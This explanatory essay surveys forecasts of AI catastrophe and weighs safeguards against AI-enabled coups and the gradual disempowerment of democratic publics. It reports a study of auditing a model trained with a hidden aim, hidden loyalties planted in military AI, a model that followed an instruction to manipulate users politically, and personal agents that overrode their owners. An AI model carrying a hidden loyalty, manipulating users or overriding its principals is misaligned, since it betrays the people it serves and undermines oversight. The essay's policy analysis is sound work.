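Katja Grace and colleagues ran the largest survey of AI researchers in late 2023, with 2,778 respondents who had published at leading conferences. The median estimate was a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. Other respondents answered a narrower question, about that outcome resulting from people's inability to control AI, and their median was 10%. A narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one that contains it, so the wording alone had a large effect on the answers.

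In the same survey, more than 70% of the researchers thought that authoritarian rulers using AI to control their people deserved substantial or extreme concern. This question is more relevant to democracy than the one about extinction, but the researchers were rating how much concern the scenario deserved, not how likely it was. Only about 15% of the people Grace's team contacted took part, and those most interested in the risks may have been more likely to respond.

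Superforecasters, people who had been unusually accurate on earlier questions, have given lower estimates. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, they gave a median chance of 0.38% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the tournament's AI experts gave 3%. The two groups exchanged arguments for months, but their estimates hardly moved closer together.

The superforecasters' track record gives their estimates some weight, but they earned it on questions that resolved within a year or two. They also expected slower AI progress than the experts did. They gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, compared with the experts' 8.6%, and AI reached it in July 2025. People who expect AI to develop slowly will naturally give a lower estimate of the harm it could do, so the superforecasters' 0.38%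 is probably too low given the progress since then.

Individual estimates range even more widely. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) quotes the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton as giving a 10% chance that AI wipes out humanity within 20 years and "more than 50%" for "the existential threat". The forum post *concentration risk is probably more important than alignment* gives a probability above 50% that the current path leads by default to stable autocracy. The post includes a simulation in which the chance to intervene closes around 2027, but the writer expects to be wrong in several specific ways, so it deserves little weight as a forecast.

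### Why the numbers cannot be compared

| Forecast | Outcome | Condition | By when | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nonplus, 2026 | Fewer than 25 people control the future | Superintelligence this century and solved alignment | No single date | About 23% |
| Critch, 2024 | Humanity does not survive AI | None | No single date | About 85% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | None | No single date | 5% (median) |
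| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | None | 2100 | 0.38% (median) |
| Hinton | AI wipes out humanity | None | Within 20 years | 10% |
| Hubinger, 2026 | AI kills all humans | None | Within 10 years | Over 10% |

The estimate in the last row comes from a September 2026 post on X by Evan Hubinger, the head of alignment science at Anthropic. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that such percentages sound scientific but have no data behind them. Her article also changes Hubinger's timeframe from "within the next decade", which means by 2036, to by 2030.

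Her objection is fair if people treat these figures as measurements. The figures can still be useful for showing how worried somebody is, since a person who says 10% should be willing to pay more for prevention than a person who says 0.4%. Sienicki and Sienicki chose not to give a probability. They argue that each step towards a catastrophe needs its own evidence, and that evidence for one step doesn't automatically support the rest.

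The table gives no estimate of how likely a democratic public is to keep its rights but lose its influence. Suppose the country in the housing ministry example went on for a century with fair elections, rising incomes and ministers who approved whatever the systems recommended. Hinton, Hubinger and the superforecasters would not count this outcome, because everybody is alive, and nonplus would not count it, because no small group is in charge. Some of the researchers in Grace's survey might count it as severe and permanent disempowerment, while others would say that people who can still vote have not been disempowered.

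Forecasters could ask about gradual disempowerment more directly. They might estimate the chance that by 2040 a given democracy raises less than a third of its revenue from people's wages and spending, or that a new government fails to change a major budget because its ministries cannot produce an alternative. These questions would resolve within a working life, so the forecasters would find out who had been right.

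### What the public fears

Public fears about AI only partly match either route. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of August 2025, 77% of Americans worried that people could use AI to stir up political chaos, and 71% worried that it would put too many people out of work permanently. The second fear is close to the first step of gradual disempowerment, though people who expect to lose their jobs are probably thinking about their income rather than the political influence they have because the government needs their taxes.

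Most Americans also doubt the government and companies that would have to respond. In a Pew Research Center survey published in April 2025, 62% had little or no confidence that the government would regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or no confidence that companies would develop it responsibly. Demand for rules nevertheless seems to have stayed high, judging by the 2026 Quinnipiac poll on guardrails. In Britain, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found in 2025 that 72% would be more comfortable with AI if laws governed it, up from 62% about two years earlier.

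Some people would like AI to have more power. In 2021, before ChatGPT, researchers at IE University in Spain found that 51% of Europeans surveyed favoured giving some parliamentary seats to an algorithm. Support reached 66% in Spain, while most British respondents were opposed. The question was hypothetical, and many respondents may have been expressing contempt for their politicians more than trust in software. Still, a government that wanted to delegate decisions to AI could probably find voters who would welcome it.

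In a June 2025 Pew survey, about seven in ten Americans accepted at least a small role for AI in looking for fraud in benefit claims, the sort of work MiDAS did. A majority said AI should have no role in deciding how to govern the country. Many people evidently hold both views, so a ministry could automate one benefit check, budget forecast or site survey at a time and stay within what they accept for years before anyone asked them about all these uses together.

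## Safeguards proposed against each route

Most safeguards against coups limit what one person can order AI systems to do. They would not apply to a country that automated one task at a time, because it would break no law. The proposals against gradual disempowerment try to keep citizens influential when the state needs them less, and most would not stop a president from using obedient drones to seize power. Researchers have hardly tested either set of safeguards, because AI powerful enough to make them necessary doesn't exist yet. Much of the evidence comes from today's chatbots or from older institutions such as oil funds.

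### AI that refuses illegal orders

Training AI systems to follow the law, as Forethought recommends, would obstruct a coup and any illegal steps in an executive takeover. But the law is sometimes unclear, and each way of settling doubtful cases has a flaw:

- If the AI follows what a rule's author meant, the author may have intentions that nobody else can find in the text.
- If it follows a committee's reading, as people follow a supreme court's, the committee could use it to seize power. Courts can't do that now because soldiers would ignore an absurd ruling.
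- If it relies on its own reading, somebody may find a loophole that nobody foresaw.

Forethought mainly advises putting a great deal of effort into finding such cases in advance, including absurd ones. More tentatively, it suggests banning the domestic use of autonomous weapons except against foreign invaders or other AI systems, which would leave human soldiers to deal with any insurrection. A ban only on firing at citizens would still let drones block the doors of parliament, and few members would risk being shot to get past them.

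### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

An AI trained only to obey the law would still help people weaken democracy by legal means, such as lowering judges' retirement age to force them out. Anthropic tries to cover such cases in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. Anthropic wants Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that people seizing power have historically needed, and to refuse to help them, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, even if Anthropic asks. Under the constitution, Claude's support for checks and balances need not depend on the law requiring them.

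Anthropic wants Claude to judge whether power is legitimate by asking how someone is getting it, whether courts, voters or the press can check it, and whether the person is acting openly. An absolute ban covers only severe and flagrant cases, and Claude has to weigh the rest. Claude would presumably refuse to write a coup plan for a minister, but it might well write forty polite letters to retiring judges if a minister asked for them.

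In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its rulebook, the Model Spec, around five values. One is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the red lines did not change. As worded in OpenAI (2025), they commit the company to keeping humanity in control of AI and rule out using its models for mass surveillance, persecution or "eroding participation in civic processes". Under the new text, a model should warn people who are about to make a mistake but leave the decision to them, and it should support their efforts to correct the model or shut it down.

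OpenAI's rules seem to cover the concentration of power less fully than Anthropic's. In *Thoughts on Claude's Constitution*, the OpenAI researcher Boaz Barak praised Anthropic's attention to takeovers by people. A commenter pressed him on what OpenAI expects its own models to do. Barak thinks preventing such a takeover will depend more on human decisions than on how models behave.

Neither company's rules would offer much protection in the housing ministry case. The minister won her office fairly, nothing is secret and she asked for the plan, so Claude would have little reason to treat the request as illegitimate. Anthropic accepts that people may rely on AI as they rely on a good doctor, provided their trust depends on how reliable the AI is, and the ministry's system is reliable. An OpenAI model might explain the alternatives to her better, but if she only wants one plan to sign, writing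 it is faithful to her intent.

Training on these documents seems to change models' behaviour. Lawfare cites a report by Anthropic that training on the constitution improved Claude's alignment and that the improvement survived later training. *How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* breaks the documents into rules that researchers can test, 205 for Anthropic and 197 for OpenAI, and describes a way to pressure models over several turns of conversation. In tests of this sort, GPT-4o had a violation rate of about 12% against OpenAI's rules, and the later GPT-5.2 had a rate under 4%. However, GPT-5.1 followed an app developer's instruction to manipulate users politically, which comes close to what the red lines forbid. Anthropic's constitution covers only Claude models on general release, so a version built for an army could follow other rules.

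The companies can rewrite these documents, and voters cannot stop them. The political scientist Andy Hall argues in *The Enlightened Absolutists* (2026) that such constitutions do not bind the companies that write them, and that AI needs a real separation of powers. In *The Code Is Not the Law* (2026), Klaassen and Schroeder object that the word "constitution" obscures who holds the power and who is accountable for it. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI surveyed over 1,000 people worldwide, who could advise the company but not overrule it. They largely agreed with its rules, and OpenAI made some changes where they didn't.

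### Dividing control of military AI

An army that buys drones from several suppliers is less exposed to a hidden loyalty in any one supplier's machines. How much less depends on how many drones a coup needs. Suppose, for illustration, that five suppliers each provide a fifth of the drones, and each has a 5% chance of being compromised, independently of the others. If plotters need more than half the drones, at least three suppliers must be compromised. The chance of that is about 0.1%, compared with 5% if a single supplier provided all the drones.

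But if a fifth of the drones is enough for a coup because the rest would stand by, only one of the five suppliers needs to be compromised. The chance that at least one is compromised is about 23%, so buying from several makes the country less safe than buying from one. Tom Davidson thinks even a tenth of the forces could be enough in a confused crisis. Using several suppliers therefore helps most if the loyal drones would actively defend parliament. This is a good reason for Forethought's proposed ban on using autonomous weapons domestically to include its exception for fighting other AI systems.

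The suppliers also have to be independent in practice. If all five designed their drones with the same AI model, a loyalty hidden in that model could end up in every drone, so Forethought wants the design work to rely on several AI developers too.

Dividing command would limit a president who could otherwise openly command every drone, whereas the choice of suppliers would not. In one version Forethought describes, each officer would control a small group of machines, so a general could assemble a large force only through human subordinates. In the other, a large force could act as one but would need approval from several officials, and perhaps a court could veto an unlawful order.

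A rule that requires more than one person to act can leave out the most powerful person. In the United States, launching a land-based nuclear missile takes more than one officer, but the president can order the launch alone. A similar rule for drones would have to bind the head of government as well, who could still get round it by replacing officials who refused with friends. But each dismissal would take time and attract notice, both of which a plotter would want to avoid.

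Forethought also proposes a remote off-switch that doesn't depend on the AI's judgement. The switch would be useless against a president whose office controlled it, and giving it to parliament instead would make it a target for foreign intelligence services.

### Audits for hidden loyalties, and wide access

Auditors look for hidden loyalties by questioning a model, inspecting its internal workings and searching its training data. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that could examine the model itself and its training data found the aim, but the fourth, which could only question the model, did not.

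This result supports Forethought's demand that auditors see nearly everything, including the training code and the record of changes to it. The experiment was easier than a real audit because the teams had a reason to be suspicious and nobody with more advanced AI was trying to fool them.

Outsiders have seldom had such access. Linford (2026), in *Anthropic's no-veto testers signal a shift in AI oversight*, reports that Anthropic gave six researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, the same access as an employee and had no veto over what they published. An auditor who can publish is a much better safeguard than one who reports only to the company's directors. But Anthropic did this voluntarily, and a company with something to hide could decline.

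Developers can also make a loyalty harder to insert. Forethought suggests splitting the work between teams, having several people review all the code, and taking a digital fingerprint of each finished model. If someone later altered the model, its fingerprint would no longer match, but this check cannot reveal a loyalty that was already there when training ended.

Wide access would let other people check on whoever controls the best AI. If opposition parties, journalists and judges could use the same AI strategic adviser as the president, they would be more likely to see what he was planning. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) makes a broader case for access and rejects AI "whose benefits or control are concentrated in the hands of a few". The objection is that some abilities are dangerous no matter who has them. Forethought would make most strategic abilities publicly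 available, give hacking tools first to the people who defend critical systems, and keep weapons design away from the public and under several government bodies.

Users with equal access to a model may still be very unequal in how many copies they can run. A newspaper that could afford to run ten copies of an AI adviser would not match a government running ten million.

### Measures of influence and required human decisions

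Statistical offices could help the public notice a gradual loss of influence by reporting the share of national output that AI produces, separately from labour and ordinary capital. They could also track how much money AI systems spend without supervision and how many major company decisions AI effectively makes. These measurements would not stop gradual disempowerment, but they could prompt voters to act while strikes or elections were still effective.

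Such measures are easy to misread. If officials overrule a system in 1% of cases, the system may be excellent, or the officials may have stopped checking its recommendations. An agency could find out which by inserting recommendations it knows are wrong and counting how many its staff catch. Airports already do something similar by adding fake images of weapons to baggage scans.

That test would also strengthen the most common safeguard, a law requiring humans to make certain decisions. Ben Green's review gives little reason to trust such laws by themselves, because people are poor at spotting an algorithm's errors. Reviewers who regularly faced planted mistakes would have a reason to stay alert, and an agency that kept failing the test would have to slow down or hire more people. Alert reviewers would not be enough at the housing ministry, because the minister needs a second plan to make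 a real decision. The law might therefore have to require the ministry to keep enough planners to write one.

This costs money every year and looks wasteful whenever the system is right. Some people also doubt that humans should keep every decision. *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (Lovely, 2026) quotes an Axios report from November 2026 that many people inside Anthropic think humanity should surrender some decisions to superintelligent AI. Amodei, the company's chief executive, denied wanting to surrender human free will and said legitimate democratic processes should govern AI. Lovely replied that nobody had voted to build machines that make people obsolete.

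### Token taxes

Language models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and companies usually charge by the token. Irwin and colleagues propose that AI companies pay a percentage of that charge in tax. The tax would go to the country where people use the AI, wherever the computers are, so countries without AI companies would benefit too. Rates would vary between families of models, partly because the same sentence can take more tokens in one language than in another.

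An AI company could cheat by reporting too few tokens, and outsiders see only the text that comes out. Irwin and colleagues would therefore make the cloud companies that run the models responsible for auditing, in three stages:

1. The cloud company checks the reported number of tokens from outside, without examining the model.
2. If that fails, it applies a standard rate based on average use.
3. If that fails too, it inspects the model's workings directly.

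The tax has an obvious weakness where the AI company owns the cloud, because the company would have to audit itself. Someone who runs a downloaded model on their own computers has no bill to tax, which Irwin and colleagues list as an unsolved problem. They also discuss the objections that the tax could discourage innovation, that countries with powerful AI industries could block it, and that governments might do better to tax computation directly.

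Their table rates token taxes as easier to enforce than a levy on automation and less harmful to innovation than a higher corporation tax. These ratings are judgements, not based on any government's experience with the tax. The tax would apply only to final use and exempt what businesses buy from one another. The exemption avoids taxing the same work twice, but a firm that replaced its accountants with AI would pay no tax on the tokens the AI used. The tax would therefore do little to protect those jobs or the leverage that came with them.

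Revenue from a tax on token sales could still pay for pensions, but it might be harder to predict than income tax revenue. If token prices fell 13-fold in a year, in line with Epoch AI's estimate of AI's falling cost, and people used ten times as many tokens, revenue would drop by almost a quarter. If they used twenty times as many, it would rise by about half.

### Public ownership funds

Citizens who lose their wages to AI could live partly on profits if the public owned shares in the companies whose AI replaced them. A government might require large AI companies to give a public fund new shares each year, equal to 1% of their existing shares. After twenty years the fund would hold about 18% of each company if it sold none of its shares. It could then pay everyone a dividend or finance public services.

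In 1976 Alaska's voters amended the state constitution to put part of its oil revenue into a permanent fund whose principal cannot be spent. The state has paid residents a dividend from the fund since 1982. Voters have defended the fund, and in 1999 more than four in five rejected a plan to spend some of its earnings on government services. This suggests that people will keep watch over public money they didn't earn if they receive a share of it every year.

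But Alaska's constitution protects only the fund, not the dividend. After oil revenue collapsed, the governor cut the 2016 payment from about $2,050 to $1,022, and the state supreme court upheld the cut. In 2018 Alaskans elected a governor who promised to restore the dividend in full, yet the 2025 payment was only $1,000. Voters were angry and still had real elections, but a budget shortfall mostly kept them from getting the full dividend back.

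Norway's fund was worth roughly $2 trillion at the end of 2025, or more than $350,000 for each Norwegian. Parliament decides how much of it the government may spend, and citizens receive no dividend. This makes the money easier to share with future generations but leaves each citizen's claim on it less visible. The fund owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares, which gives it little control over any company. In November 2025 it voted against a Tesla pay package for Elon Musk that could be worth $1 trillion, but shareholders easily approved the package.

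An AI fund would have the same problem wherever founders held most of the votes. It would also take time to grow. Paying each person $10,000 a year from returns of 4% would require $250,000 per person, so a country would have to start the fund well before most people lost their jobs.

### Delegates and citizens' assemblies

An AI delegate would read planning notices and consultation papers for its owner, tell the council what the owner thinks, and perhaps bargain with other people's delegates. It could help people who never have time to attend a meeting. In experiments, personal agents sometimes overrode their owners' requests, though better instructions fixed many of these failures.

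Even an AI delegate that worked perfectly would have to guess its owner's opinion on matters she had never considered. In the passage Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI says its model should not treat a prediction of what the user might decide as "a decision the user has already made". A delegate could meet that standard by asking her before it sent anything, but that would take up time it was meant to save her. And a council that no longer needed her taxes could ignore even a well-argued objection.

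In a citizens' assembly, people chosen by lottery hear evidence, debate a question and make recommendations. Ireland's assembly of 99 citizens spent five weekends on abortion and, to many politicians' surprise, recommended liberal reform. About 66% of voters approved the change in a 2018 referendum. In France, President Macron promised to pass on the climate convention's 149 proposals "without filter", but he and parliament weakened or dropped many of them. Members later rated the government's response 3.3 out of 10.

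The difference suggests that an assembly has most influence when its work leads to a binding vote. An assembly could be useful against gradual disempowerment because its members do not depend on a ministry's system, as long as they can choose their own experts and commission a rival plan. AI might help assemblies work faster. In experiments that Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues published in *Science* in 2024, an AI mediator summarised what small groups had in common, and participants preferred its statements to a human mediator's 56% of the time. Whoever controlled the mediator would have some control over what the group seemed to agree on.

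### AI in the hands of voters and campaigners

The economist Lionel Page thinks AI could shift power towards ordinary citizens (*AI and democracy*, 2026). He expects people to use it to compare politicians' claims with the evidence and with their earlier statements. Politicians who knew this might make fewer dubious claims. He cites an experiment with around 3,000 participants in which people who used AI to research political questions got better at telling true claims from false ones, by about as much as people who used ordinary web searches. This suggests that the advantage of AI here is convenience more than accuracy.

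Page's other example is Rosie, software that Brazilian activists launched in 2016 to find and publish politicians' suspicious expense claims. Few volunteers would read thousands of restaurant receipts, but software can do it cheaply. Somebody still has to pursue the claims it flags, and a legislator with a safe seat may not care. Page warns that governments could use the same cheap labour to watch citizens. East Germany needed about one secret police employee or informant for every 60 people, but a state using AI could assign an AI agent to everyone.

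The political scientist David Altman is more worried about campaigners. In many places, citizens who gather enough signatures can force a referendum, and he values this as a "safety valve" for problems that parties neglect. In *The AI Democracy Dilemma* (2026), he argues that AI will make such campaigns so cheap and frequent that they damage the institution. In his hypothetical example, set in 2029, an AI system with hidden funders finds public anxiety about immigration, drafts a law for mass deportation, collects the signatures in days and fills online forums with posts from invented mothers and retired soldiers. The law passes with 58% of the vote.

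The case is difficult because real citizens cast those votes. Altman objects that nobody deliberated and that civil society, which once had to organise a campaign by persuading volunteers, played no part. The experiments on persuasion only partly support him, because open conversations with a chatbot moved votes far more than hidden persuasion did. The invented neighbours he describes might therefore achieve less than he fears.

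Page and David Altman disagree less than their examples suggest. Page says his hopeful scenario requires that AI serve each individual and that companies have little central influence over what it tells people. Altman's remedies would help meet these conditions. They include watermarks on AI-generated material, AI platforms run in the public interest and independent audits. Countries could also give people longer to debate an initiative before voting. Raising the number of signatures an initiative needs would be a poor substitute, because a well-funded AI campaign could collect them more easily than a village could.

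### Where the safeguards conflict

A single national AI project could slow an AI race, pay for more safety work and better protect models from theft, but it could also make a coup easier. Outsiders would struggle to audit it, and Forethought points out that an AI used for an internal audit might share the hidden loyalty it was meant to detect. If a government centralises anyway, Forethought proposes that courts, legislators and ideally allied countries oversee the project, and that several organisations sell access to its models.

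Refusals also give an AI developer some say over what an elected government may do, because a system that won't help with illegitimate power has to judge what is illegitimate. The Pentagon's fear that a restricted model might stop working during an operation was partly about this. Banning only a few flagrant acts limits the developer's influence, but it also lets through more illegitimate requests that are politely worded.

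Redistribution makes people more dependent on the state just as they lose the means to put pressure on it. A government could reduce that dependence by giving citizens shares outright, because confiscating property is harder than cutting a payment. Russia tried something like this in the early 1990s, when it gave almost every citizen a voucher for shares in state companies. Many people sold theirs cheaply, and a few buyers built large holdings. A ban on selling would prevent that, but citizens would then rely on the state to hold and manage the shares for them.

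A country that restrains itself may also fall behind. If a rule cut annual growth from 5% to 4%, the economy would be 17% smaller after twenty years than without it. If AI made 20% growth possible and a similar rule held it to 15%, the economy would be 57% smaller after the same period. The pressure to drop a safeguard could therefore be strongest when AI is most powerful. nonplus ranks an autocracy overtaking the democracies among the most likely ways for a few people to gain control of the future.

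Some safeguards are less burdensome. Requiring several officials to approve domestic drone use would not slow an army abroad, and testing whether officials catch planted errors takes few resources. Limits on how far firms or armies may automate are more burdensome, and countries would find them easier to accept if others did too. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but neither government explained how the other could verify compliance.
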